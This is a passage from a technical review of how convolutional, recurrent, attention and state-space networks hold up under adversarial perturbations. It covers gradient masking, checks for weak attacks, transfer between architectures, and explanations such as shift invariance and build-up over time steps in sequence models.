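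An audio experiment comes closer to swapping one layer type for another. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the Lens of Adversary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained three networks to recognise 527 kinds of sound in YouTube clips. One is a ResNet. The other two begin with convolutional layers, followed by recurrent layers in one and self-attention layers in the other. The attack computed a single perturbation for all clips, with an L2 budget of 0.3. The metrics are mean average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, and the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking measure from the medical studies above.

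| Network | Average precision | Loss | AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.352 to 0.214 | 0.138 | 0.966 to 0.873 | 0.093 |
| Convolution, then recurrence | 0.356 to 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.966 to 0.810 | 0.156 |
| Convolution, then self-attention | 0.392 to 0.104 | 0.288 | 0.967 to 0.865 | 0.102 |

The convolutional network loses the least average precision and AUC, which Li and colleagues suspect is due to gradient masking. The self-attention model loses far more average precision than the recurrent one but less AUC. The self-attention scores come from a separate experiment at the same budget, so small differences in set-up could contribute. Using the same perturbation for all clips is also a weaker test than making a new one for each clip, and it mainly measures weaknesses that many clips share.

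Training may matter as much on time series as it does on images. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (Kroll, 2025) compared three models that learn features from unlabelled time series, using an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on 128 UCR datasets. The most robust, TS2Vec, lost at most 8% of its accuracy. Kroll attributes this to its training objective rather than its type of layer. The objective compares representations of the same series at individual points in time.

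### Why a changed feature vector may not be a possible packet

An image attack directly changes the pixels that the model takes as input. An intrusion detector's input is usually a set of statistics calculated from packets, which an attacker can change only through the packets they send. A change to these statistics therefore matters in practice only if some real sequence of packets can produce it.

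Many combinations of feature values are impossible. For example, a flow of 10 packets that lasts 2 seconds has a rate of 5 packets per second. FGSM changes each of these numbers independently, so it might raise the duration to 2.2 seconds and the rate to 5.5 while leaving the count at 10. But 5.5 packets per second for 2.2 seconds would be 12.1 packets. An attack can also push a minimum above the corresponding mean, or produce a fraction of a packet.

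Raj and colleagues' 30 features include the source and destination ports and the transport protocol, which is encoded as a whole number. A value between two of these protocol codes represents no protocol. Other features count packets in the reverse direction, and these counts depend partly on how the victim's machine responds. The features also include the flow's identifier and timestamp. If network attacks of one type occurred close together in the recording, a model could learn to recognise them by their time, and perturbing the timestamp would then be a poor test of how well the model recognises malicious behaviour.

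The budget also allows a different change in each feature's original units, because each feature is scaled to a standard deviation of one. If packet counts have a standard deviation of 20, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 0.2 packets, which rounding removes. If the data rate has a standard deviation of 1 million bytes per second, the same budget allows a change of 10,000 bytes per second. Raj and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size, but concede in their limitations that the FGSM and PGD examples are "broken network packet samples".

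One partial remedy is to divide the features into two groups. Liu and colleagues, who studied recurrent intrusion detectors, call a feature functional if changing it would stop the traffic from arriving or serving its purpose. Their attack changes only the other features. In a packet flood, for example, timing is functional and must stay fixed, while certain statistics about the host can change. This preserves the traffic's purpose better than an unrestricted attack does, but the attack still alters features rather than packets, so an attacker would need to find packets whose statistics match the altered values.

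Longari and colleagues keep their altered messages closer to real ones by rounding each altered signal to a value that the packet can hold and changing only packets that the attacker injects. When an intrusion gradually moved a signal to a false value, hiding it from the detector often produced a packet so close to normal traffic that the intrusion lost its intended effect. Counting such cases as missed intrusions lowers recall and F1 even though the attacker has gained nothing.

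Sensor readings have physical constraints. An aircraft's successive positions, for example, have to agree with its reported speed and heading, and an attack that changes each number separately can break that agreement. Plain attacks also leave visible traces in a time series. In tests by Sokerin and colleagues, detectors of iterative FGSM had an average F1 of about 76%. A second check of this kind could stop an adversarial example that fooled the classifier, whatever its architecture.

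## Could a small drop mean only that the attack failed?

A small drop in accuracy can mean that a model has few adversarial examples within the budget, or that the attack missed the ones that exist. The best-known cause of such misses is gradient masking, in which a model lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The four broken defences evaluated on CIFAR-10 kept between 0% and 9% accuracy.

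Those defences masked gradients by design. Ordinary networks can do it by accident, and each architecture has its own way of doing so.

### How each architecture can hide its gradient

An LSTM gate computes s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope is s(1 − s). The slope is 0.25 for a half-open gate and about 0.001 for a gate at 0.999. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope, so a saturated gate shrinks the gradient that the attacker needs. If an LSTM loses little accuracy under PGD, its gates may have filtered out the perturbation, as Raj and colleagues suggested, or they may only have kept the attack from finding a more damaging one.

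Vanishing gradients over long time spans can have the same effect. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the gradient components for recent inputs can stay large while those for distant inputs shrink. An attack like HotFlip would then keep choosing late words and might never try an early word that could change the predicted class.

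In a network with ReLUs, the loss's derivative with respect to a pixel is exactly zero if every path from the pixel to the loss passes through a unit with a negative input. FGSM then doesn't change the pixel, even if slightly increasing its value would activate one of those units. *SOAR* (2020) checks for flat regions by counting the nonzero entries of the gradient.

In a Transformer, the gradient through the attention weights nearly vanishes when one score is much higher than the rest. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes this as a problem for training too. If there are only two tokens and one scores 10 below the other, its attention weight is 0.000045. A linear estimate from the slope at that point is that raising its score by 12 would increase the weight to about 0.0006, but the weight would actually become 0.88.

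Training can mask gradients in any of these architectures. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) added label smoothing to adversarial training, and the resulting model seemed more robust under PGD because the attack failed. If only one of two architectures is trained with label smoothing, gradient masking may explain part of the gap between them under PGD.

### A one-variable example

Suppose a classifier has a single input x, which lies between 0 and 1 and is now 0.5. The attacker may change it by up to 0.1. The logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one is

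m(x) = 4 + 0.01x − 8 · s(400(x − 0.55))

so the classifier is wrong wherever m is negative. At 0.5 the gate s is almost completely closed and m is 4.005. At 0.56 it is almost completely open and m is −3.85. The wrong label begins just above 0.55, only half the budget away.

At x = 0.5, the gate contributes a slope of only −0.000007, while the unimportant term 0.01x contributes +0.01. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about −0.0002. FGSM uses only the sign of this gradient, which is negative, so it moves x left to 0.4. There m is 4.004 and the label is still correct. PGD reaches the same point in smaller steps.

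Without the term 0.01x, the gradient's sign would be right and FGSM would succeed. A tiny gradient therefore stops a sign-based attack only if it rounds to zero or an irrelevant term outweighs it.

### The standard checks

**PGD should find at least as many adversarial examples as FGSM within the same budget**, because it can correct its direction after each step. If it finds fewer, it is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss, or its steps are too small. PGD finds fewer than FGSM on all of Galib and Bashyal's brain-signal networks. This comparison doesn't reveal the problem in the one-variable example, because both attacks fail equally there.

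**More steps and restarts should eventually stop lowering accuracy.** If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, the search was too short. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) kept doubling the number of PGD steps until accuracy stopped falling, and used a loss based on logits to avoid a saturated output softmax. But a stable result from one starting point is not enough. In the example, a thousand steps from 0.5 still end at 0.4. A random start above about 0.518 leads PGD to the wrong label, and 41% of the allowed range lies above 0.518, so at least one of ten random starts succeeds with a probability of 99.5%. Athalye and colleagues also suggest trying 100,000 or more random points without any gradient. In the example, a quarter of the allowed range has the wrong label, so a few random points would probably include one that the model gets wrong.

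**A very large budget should bring accuracy to zero.** With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. In the example, the attack moves left at any budget and never succeeds. The comparison on kidney tissue by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues looks doubtful by this standard. With a budget of about 25 grey levels, PGD still failed on more than a third of the tiles for both the ResNet and the Vision Transformer, so the attack was probably weaker than it should have been.

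Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, because an attacker who can read the weights can also run any black-box attack. One version of the training method in *SOAR* produced a network with 89.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD, but adversarial examples transferred from other models reduced its accuracy to 2.86%.

An undefended LSTM in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) passes the same check. It classifies programs by their sequence of API calls (requests to other software such as the operating system). A white-box attack succeeded in 100% of cases, an attack computed on a substitute model in 99.99%, and random insertions in 22.97%. The LSTM's gates and the length of its input sequences did not protect it from a gradient-based attack.

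The one-variable classifier fails the check. A second model with a gentler gate, s(10(x − 0.55)), has a slope of about −19 at 0.5. An attack on that model moves the input right to 0.6, which also fools the original. Athalye and colleagues use a similar method in a white-box attack, keeping the original layer for predictions and replacing it with a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient.

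Passing every check is still not proof. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs may miss some cases. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise to the network and, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued against treating these signs as conclusive.

A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an attack. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu et al., 2019) calculates a size below which no change to the input can alter the prediction of a recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs. An attack instead finds a size at which some change does alter the prediction. If the certificate rules out successful changes smaller than 0.04 and PGD finds one at 0.05, a better attack could reduce that size by at most 0.01.

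### Why standard attacks may miss weaknesses in attention

Most standard image attacks were developed on convolutional networks, and *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains why they may work less well on Transformers. In the paper's test on one photograph, the gradient through the attention weights in ViT and DeiT models was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. PGD therefore works mainly through the values, almost as if the attention weights were constant.

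The attention weights can still change a lot. Queries and keys depend on learned matrices, and the product of these matrices determines how strongly a change in a token affects its attention scores. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest stretching factor of this product rose from about 0.8 before training to 61 afterwards. In DeiT-B, it reached 175.

Lovisotto and colleagues designed an attack called Attention-Fool, which adds attention scores to the loss. For one attention head, the extra term is

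(1/n) · Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ

where n is the number of tokens and Bⱼᵢ is the score between token j's query and the key of the attacked token i. Raising it draws the attention of all tokens to the attacked patch. Because B is the score before the softmax, a saturated softmax doesn't shrink this term's gradient. A second version uses only the query of the class token, an extra token that collects the evidence for the final decision.

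The test used 1,000 ImageNet images. PGD ran for 250 steps and could change the pixels in one 16-by-16 patch in the top left corner by any amount. The table gives robust accuracy with the class-token version of the attention term. With momentum, each step follows a running average of the gradients.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-B, 384-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
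| PGD | 55.1% | 13.5% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| PGD with attention term | | 2.6% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| PGD with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| PGD with both | | 0.1% | 13.1% | 40.6% |

Plain PGD understated the weakness of these Transformers, but attention explains only part of this. For DeiT-B, the attention term lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, while momentum, which is unrelated to attention, lowers it by 19.2. Even plain PGD puts ViT-B and DeiT-B far below ResNet-50, so the models' order comes from the type of perturbation, a small patch with no limit on how far its pixels can change. The patch's corner position may also favour ResNet-50, since Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could harm a convolutional network more.

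The attention term made a much larger difference on DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a Transformer. On 100 images, a patch covering less than 0.64% of each image lowered one version's mean average precision from 54.4 to 31.8 with the ordinary loss, and to 2.1 with the attention term added.

### What Patch-Fool found

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, also attacked single patches without limiting the change to each pixel. They added up the attention each patch received in the fifth layer and chose the patch with the highest total. They then altered that patch to jointly increase both the classification loss and the attention it received. For ResNets, they chose the patch with the largest average gradient.

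On 2,500 ImageNet images, a one-patch attack reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. Under ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S had been 18.7 points more accurate than ResNet-50. The larger models, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, were much closer, at 22.1% and 22.6%. These attacks used only the ordinary classification loss.

Targeting attention contributed little to this reversal. When Fu and colleagues chose the patch at random, DeiT-S's accuracy still fell to 7.4%, compared with 31.6% for ResNet-50. Simply adding the attention term to the loss weakened the attack on DeiT-B, raising the model's accuracy from 22.1% to 63.5%. After they removed the part of the gradient that conflicted with the attention term, accuracy fell to 19.0%, so the term lowered accuracy by about three points at best.

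The size of the change to each pixel mattered far more. The next table gives accuracy when the attack may change one patch, within an L-infinity limit.

| Limit inside the patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 64/255 | 30.8% | 29.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| None | 6.3% | 24.0% |

DeiT-S is ahead of ResNet-50 up to about 64/255 and behind at 128/255. The order also depends on whether the altered pixels are confined to one patch. The attack could alter 0.5% of all pixels, about as many as one patch contains. When those pixels had to be inside one patch, DeiT-S kept 7.9% and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. When they could be anywhere in the image, DeiT-S kept 3.6% and ResNet-50 kept 0.2%.

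Lovisotto and colleagues criticised Patch-Fool's attention term because it measures attention after the softmax, where the gradient can vanish. They tested the term using PGD with momentum and a fixed patch position. ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy when the loss included the attention term but only 3.1% under the ordinary classification loss, so the term weakened the attack in this test.

Pretraining also affects how well patches work. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, made patches with simulated fabric creases to stop four Vision Transformers from recognising people. Success rates ranged from 40.0% to 99.97%, although all four models had the same basic design. For the two models with supervised pretraining, the rate was 66.4% after pretraining on ImageNet-1k and 40.0% after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k. Cools and colleagues optimised a patch for each Transformer,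 so the transfer they describe from convolutional networks to Transformers is of the technique rather than of the adversarial examples.

### Transfer between convolutional networks and Transformers

A transfer attack can show that a model with masked gradients is vulnerable, because the attack doesn't need that model's gradients. If the attack fails, the target may be robust, or the attack may have exploited a weakness that only the source model has.

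Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, compared a ViT, two ResNets and three models they call hybrids (DeiT, ConViT and Swin). Although the title mentions security, all the data are ordinary images. They kept each pretrained network fixed, trained a new final layer for each of three datasets, and used only images that all six models classified correctly. They ran ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 on each model and tested the resulting images on the other five.

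The main results are normalised scores, not success rates. Each combines a model's five transfer rates by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. On CIFAR-100:

| Model | Score as source (higher means it fools others more) | Score as target (higher means others fool it more) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Hybrids, average | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ResNets, average | 0.59 | 0.96 |

By these scores, examples made with the ViT transfer best to other models, and the ViT is the hardest to fool with examples made with other models. The choice of models doesn't seem to explain its low score as a target, since three of the five models used to attack it also use attention. But there is only one ViT, and it has more weights than either ResNet.

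*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports accuracy for each pair of source and target models. The sources were three small convolutional networks and ViT-Tiny, and the targets were seven larger convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. Each model had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one, and had a budget of 16/255. The table averages the paper's results on 2,000 ImageNet images. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

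| Training of source and target | Convolutional to convolutional | Convolutional to ViT | ViT to convolutional | ViT to ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 27.3% | 52.4% | 41.1% | 33.9% |
| Adversarial, ordinary | 22.2% | 34.7% | 34.3% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 46.7% | 54.9% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial, adversarial | 9.0% | 19.3% | 23.8% | 6.9% |

With ordinary training, adversarial examples transfer better within an architecture family than between families. Clean accuracy was 83.8% for ViT-B/16 and averaged 77.5% for the convolutional targets. From these baselines, examples transferred from convolutional to attention models lowered accuracy by 31 points, and those transferred the other way lowered it by 36. ViT-Tiny was a weaker source against convolutional targets than the small convolutional networks were, so the ViT's high score as a source in Li and colleagues'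 tests doesn't generalize to every Transformer.

The source model's training can matter as much as its architecture. An ordinary ViT-B/16 keeps 52.4% against adversarial examples made on ordinary convolutional networks and 34.7% against those made on adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely more on whole objects and less on texture, so attacks on them damage features that many models share.

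A better attack also makes a Transformer look weaker without any change to the source or the target. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, compared seven attacks with a budget of 16/255, using convolutional networks as sources. Their own attack looks for adversarial examples in regions where both the loss and its gradient change little, on the theory that such examples depend less on details of the source. Success rates for the weakest and the strongest of the seven were:

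| Source | Target | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | ViT-B/16 | 20.8% | 62.8% |
| Inception-v4 | ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 91.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 17.2% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 81.3% | 97.9% |

The convolutional targets remain easier to fool, but a researcher who used only the weakest attack would have concluded that adversarial examples made with Inception-v4 rarely fool a Vision Transformer.

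Low transfer is therefore useful evidence of how well a model resists an attacker who has only a particular source model and attack, but it is weak evidence of white-box robustness. The ordinary ViT-B/16 tested by Awad and colleagues still made about half of its predictions correctly on adversarial examples from convolutional networks at a budget of 16/255. At almost the same budget on ImageNet, white-box attacks by Mahmood and colleagues reduced every Vision Transformer they tested to 0% accuracy.

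### Judging robustness by the structure of gradients

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), a measure of robustness that needs no attack. It is based on the hypothesis that a robust model's gradient follows the visible structure of an image, while a weaker model's gradient is more fragmented.

SGA computes the gradient of the loss for an image once and reduces it to the signs of its entries. It then finds the edges in both the image and this sign map and measures how well they coincide, for example by

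2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A and B are the two sets of edge pixels. If each set has 1,000 pixels and they share 300, the score is 0.3. A model's score is the average over a few images, usually ten, which need no labels and need not resemble the model's test data.

Wang and colleagues tested 38 image classifiers and models that combine vision and language. Within each group of comparable models, they counted how many pairs SGA ranked in the same order as 50-step PGD. Agreement averaged 83.7%, against 50% for guessing, and was 9.4 percentage points higher than for the best existing alternative. Shuffling the positions of the gradient entries reduced agreement to 62.1%, so much of the agreement depends on how the entries are arranged. SGA ranked 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours for one classifier.

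SGA works less well on plain Transformers. Among models of the same type, agreement was 98% to 100% for ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin, but 78% to 94% for ViT and XCiT, even with the best settings for each type. The gradients of ViT and XCiT form patchy patterns, which may lower their scores for reasons unrelated to robustness. SGA is therefore a doubtful way to compare convolutional networks with Transformers.

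SGA is also not yet a test for gradient masking. It depends on the gradient too, and its agreement with PGD doesn't show that it would expose a model on which PGD fails. Wang and colleagues propose it as a first screening before full attacks. A disagreement between SGA and PGD shows how they could be used together. An adversarially trained ViT-L/14 ranks first among seven vision-language models under PGD, but usually fifth under SGA. Either SGA underrates this model or PGD missed many of its adversarial examples. A stronger attack that found those examples would confirm the second explanation.

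## Which features of convolution, recurrence and attention could explain the drops?

No single feature explains the measured drops. The number of inputs helps explain why all three families are vulnerable, but it can't explain a gap between two models that take the same input. Three features that could explain such a gap have been studied through controlled changes to one component: shift invariance in small convolutional networks, the scaling of outputs in state-space models, and a few very large activations in Transformers. The evidence on high-frequency patterns and on how the effect of a changed word spreads comes from comparing models that differ in many other ways. The proof that attention has no global limit on its sensitivity concerns the worst possible input, and no attack has tested whether it matters in practice.

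### The number of inputs

According to the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this to the square root of d. They start from the fact that a small L-infinity attack with budget ε raises the loss by about

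ε · (|∂L/∂x₁| + … + |∂L/∂x_d|)

A unit with more inputs normally starts training with smaller weights, about 1/√d each for d inputs, because its output would otherwise grow with the number of inputs. In a single linear unit with 1,000 inputs, each weight is about 0.032, so an attack that can change each input by up to 0.01 shifts the output by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.032, or 0.32. With 10,000 inputs, each weight is 0.01 and the shift is 1. Because the weights are smaller, ten times as many inputs make the attack only about three times as effective.

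In a deep network, the derivative of the output with respect to one input is a sum over all paths between them. Standard initialisation makes the variance of each weight inversely proportional to the number of connections entering its unit, which offsets the number of paths. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore obtain the same square-root law for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, whatever their depth or width. The proof applies only to networks before training and doesn't cover residual connections or attention. Some details of the architecture do matter, since replacing strided convolutions (filters that skip positions) with average pooling reduces the gradient.

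To test the law on trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information. At each size they trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights and a very similar structure. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but on larger images the sum of absolute derivatives grew linearly with √d, and PGD with a budget of about a fifth of a grey level caused more errors. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size and, when strong enough, removed it.

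This is good evidence that input size matters, and a reason not to compare drops on CIFAR-10 with drops on ImageNet. A 224 by 224-pixel ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so the law predicts that the same budget raises the loss about seven times as much. But input size can't explain a gap between a ResNet and a Vision Transformer that take images of the same size.

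### High-frequency patterns

One possible explanation for the drops is that attention averages features, while convolution can also take differences between them. Attention weights are never negative and sum to one, so each output is an average. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with broad shapes at low frequencies and fine texture at high ones. Suppose a row of features alternates between 10 and −10, which is a high-frequency pattern. Averaging each pair of neighbours gives 0 everywhere, while a row of constant 10s, which has zero frequency, stays at 10. A convolutional filter with weights of ½ and −½ keeps the alternating row at full strength and turns the constant row into zeros.

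In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) found this pattern in trained networks. A Vision Transformer tended to weaken high frequencies in its features, while a ResNet strengthened them. Within the Transformer, the fully connected layers and the earliest attention layers strengthened high frequencies, and the later attention layers weakened them. A theoretical analysis, *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022), treats a whole attention block as a filter that passes only low frequencies, with skip connections merely slowing the loss of fine detail. Park and Kim's result for the earliest attention layers suggests that this theory describes the trend over many layers better than it describes each layer.

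Park and Kim added random noise to images in one narrow frequency band at a time. The ResNet lost more accuracy under high-frequency noise, and the Vision Transformer was more vulnerable to low-frequency noise. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) removed high frequencies from ImageNet photographs and also found that convolutional networks depend more on them.

None of these tests used gradients, and results on random noise poorly predict results on adversarial examples. One gradient-based test fits the idea that the two families are vulnerable at different frequencies, but the convolutional models did better in it. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews attacks by Kim and colleagues that changed either the strength of the waves in an image or their phase, which is the position of their crests. Phase changes too small to notice greatly reduced the accuracy of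 ViT, DeiT and Swin, while ResNets remained relatively stable.

Shao and colleagues' results also cast doubt on averaging as the main cause of the Transformers' lead. Under AutoAttack, Swin-S did worse than a ResNet even though its attention averages. MLP-Mixer did better than any of the convolutional networks even though it doesn't average, since it mixes patches with ordinary weights that can be negative.

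Park and Kim suggest a second possible reason, that attention flattens the loss. They found that the loss curves less sharply in the Vision Transformer than in the ResNet when the network's weights change. An attacker changes the input instead, but the two are related because, in a first layer that computes Wx, a small change to W can have the same effect on the output as a small change to x.

Training for flatness does seem to help, since the most robust model that Shao and colleagues tested was the ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which scored 59.8%. Mondal and Jagtap attribute a score of 59.8% to frequency-aware adversarial training, apparently confusing it with this result, so the score doesn't support the frequency explanation.

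### Shift invariance

A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions makes the same prediction when the image shifts. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this invariance can bring two classes much closer together.

The paper's simplest example has two images, both grey (0) except for one pixel, which is white (1) in the first image and black (−1) in the second. A linear classifier that is allowed to use the pixel's position can separate the images with a margin of 2, so an attacker has to turn the pixel grey, an L2 change of 1, to reach the boundary.

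A shift-invariant linear classifier must treat every position alike, so it can use only the sum of the pixels. The sum is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one, whatever the image size, and the margin becomes

2/√d

where d is the number of pixels. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the margin is 2/28, or about 0.07. An attacker reaches the boundary by lowering each of the 784 pixels by 1/784, about 0.0013, which leaves the white dot plainly visible. Singla and colleagues proved that certain infinitely wide convolutional networks behave in the same way. Real networks that they trained on the two images agreed well with the theory: the L2 distance to an adversarial example was close to 1 for a fully connected network and about 1/√d for a convolutional one.

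They also varied shift invariance in otherwise identical networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had one layer of 1,000 filters, each 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, which makes the network fully connected. Padding the image with pixels from its opposite edge lets the filter slide. The share of images that kept their predicted class after a random shift rose from 18% without padding to 38% with 20 pixels of padding, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28. The more shift-invariant networks were less accurate under ten steps of PGD, in both L2 and L-infinity.

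This is the closest to a controlled test of convolution itself. However, padding also increases the number of positions the network averages over, and a single-layer network for digits is much simpler than a modern ResNet.

For larger networks, Singla and colleagues report only correlations between shift invariance and robustness. On ImageNet, predictions stayed the same after a shift 83.5% of the time for ViT-B/16 and 78.1% for ViT-B/32, compared with 87.2% and 88.3% for two Big Transfer ResNets. The Transformers were also more accurate under PGD. But in tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101x1, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, were about equally accurate under PGD. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the level of DeiT-S without changing its shift invariance, because the activation function is applied separately at each position.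 Convolution's shift invariance therefore did not prevent a ResNet from matching a Transformer.

Shift invariance can even improve robustness. Singla and colleagues made two artificial datasets with 2,000 inputs per example. In the first, each class consisted of random vectors at right angles to each other. In the second, one class consisted of waves with odd frequencies and the other of waves with even frequencies. The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example, so higher values mean greater robustness.

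| Data and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

(Here n controls how many vectors or frequencies the data contain.)

A shifted wave is still a combination of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new directions to the data. But the shifted copies of a single random vector span all 2,000 dimensions. A shift-invariant network has to give all those copies the same class, which leaves less distance between the classes.

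The margin seems to matter more than the number of dimensions. In a third dataset, each class had a shared component that kept the two classes apart. Adding vectors clearly reduced the fully connected network's average distance when this component was absent, but when it was strong, the distance was 0.17 to 0.18 for every n. Whether shift invariance hurts on photographs therefore depends on how much it narrows the margin there, and the padding test on digits can't show that.

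### Build-up over time steps

A recurrent network can accumulate small changes because each state depends on the one before it. In the simplest case the state is a single number, hₜ = a · hₜ₋₁ + xₜ. If an attacker raises every input by 0.01, the last of n states rises by

0.01 · (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

Over 100 steps, this is about 0.1 for a = 0.9, 0.63 for a = 0.99 and 1.7 for a = 1.01. Random changes of the same size would partly cancel, as they do across the pixels of an image. A value of a that preserves information from early inputs also preserves early perturbations.

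Qi and colleagues derived limits on this effect for state-space models. For a perturbation with mean μ and a mean square of at most M at each step, the expected squared change in the output lies between

μ² c₁ · Σⱼ pⱼ (CⱼBⱼ)² and c₂ M · Σⱼ qⱼ (CⱼBⱼ)²

B controls how an input enters the state, and C controls how the state reaches the output. pⱼ and qⱼ are the products of the state matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalue magnitudes over j − 1 steps, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Qi and colleagues conclude that models with fixed update rules can't avoid some build-up, which limits what adversarial training can achieve.

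The lower limit is weaker than that conclusion suggests. It is zero if the perturbation averages zero, which can easily happen when an attack raises some inputs and lowers others. It levels off on long sequences if all eigenvalues have magnitude below one. Training can also reduce it by changing B and C.

For Mamba, whose rules depend on the input, Qi and colleagues argue that the error could explode. Their reason is that the formula

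B̄ = (exp(ΔA) − I)(ΔA)⁻¹ΔB

contains the inverse of ΔA, which becomes very large as the step size Δ approaches zero. But exp(ΔA) − I shrinks at the same rate, and the two effects cancel. With A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.001, B̄ is about 0.001, so a tiny step makes the input's influence tiny too. An explosion of this kind could come only from rounding errors in the computation.

Their measurements still support some build-up. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the state-space layer in every model increased the difference between clean and attacked features, by more than fortyfold in Mamba trained with TRADES. Yet after PGD training, Mamba had the highest accuracy of the five models under AutoAttack, so a large internal difference did not necessarily mean a large drop in accuracy.

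Attention layers and ordinary linear layers reduced the difference again. Attention reduced it by more than 90% on training images but by only about 60% on test images, which fits the overfitting that Qi and colleagues observed in Mega, the model with attention. To find out whether rescaling alone would help, they added a small module after the state-space layer in S4 and DSS:

y′ = σ(L₁(y)) ⊙ y + σ(L₂(y))

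L₁ and L₂ are learned linear maps, and σ is an activation function. The first term scales each output by a factor that depends on the output itself, much as an LSTM's gate does. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

| Model and training | No module | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, PGD | 30.9% | 32.8% | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| S4, TRADES | 30.6% | 35.9% | 34.7% | 34.0% |
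| DSS, PGD | 31.7% | 28.5% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| DSS, TRADES | 32.6% | 37.6% | 35.2% | 36.8% |

The module improves 11 of the 12 results, by 1.6 to 5.4 points. The exception is DSS with PGD training and ReLU, which loses 3.2 points under AutoAttack even though it gains 3.4 points under ten-step PGD. Qi and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they report improved robust accuracy with every activation function. With TRADES and ReLU, DSS reaches 37.5% without attention, the same as Mega. The module adds weights, so some of the gain could come from a larger model.

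### Can gates filter a perturbation?

The gates of an LSTM have no separate signal that identifies which part of an input is adversarial, although the success of this scaling module makes it plausible that they could filter out an attack. A forget gate well below one shrinks a perturbation in the memory cell and useful information by the same factor, while a gate near one preserves both.

An attacker can also change the gates. Suppose a memory cell holds 5 and its forget gate is 0.90. A small change to the input that lowers the gate to 0.88 removes another 0.1 from the cell, even if the candidate for new content doesn't change. The same change to the gate has a larger effect when the cell holds a larger value.

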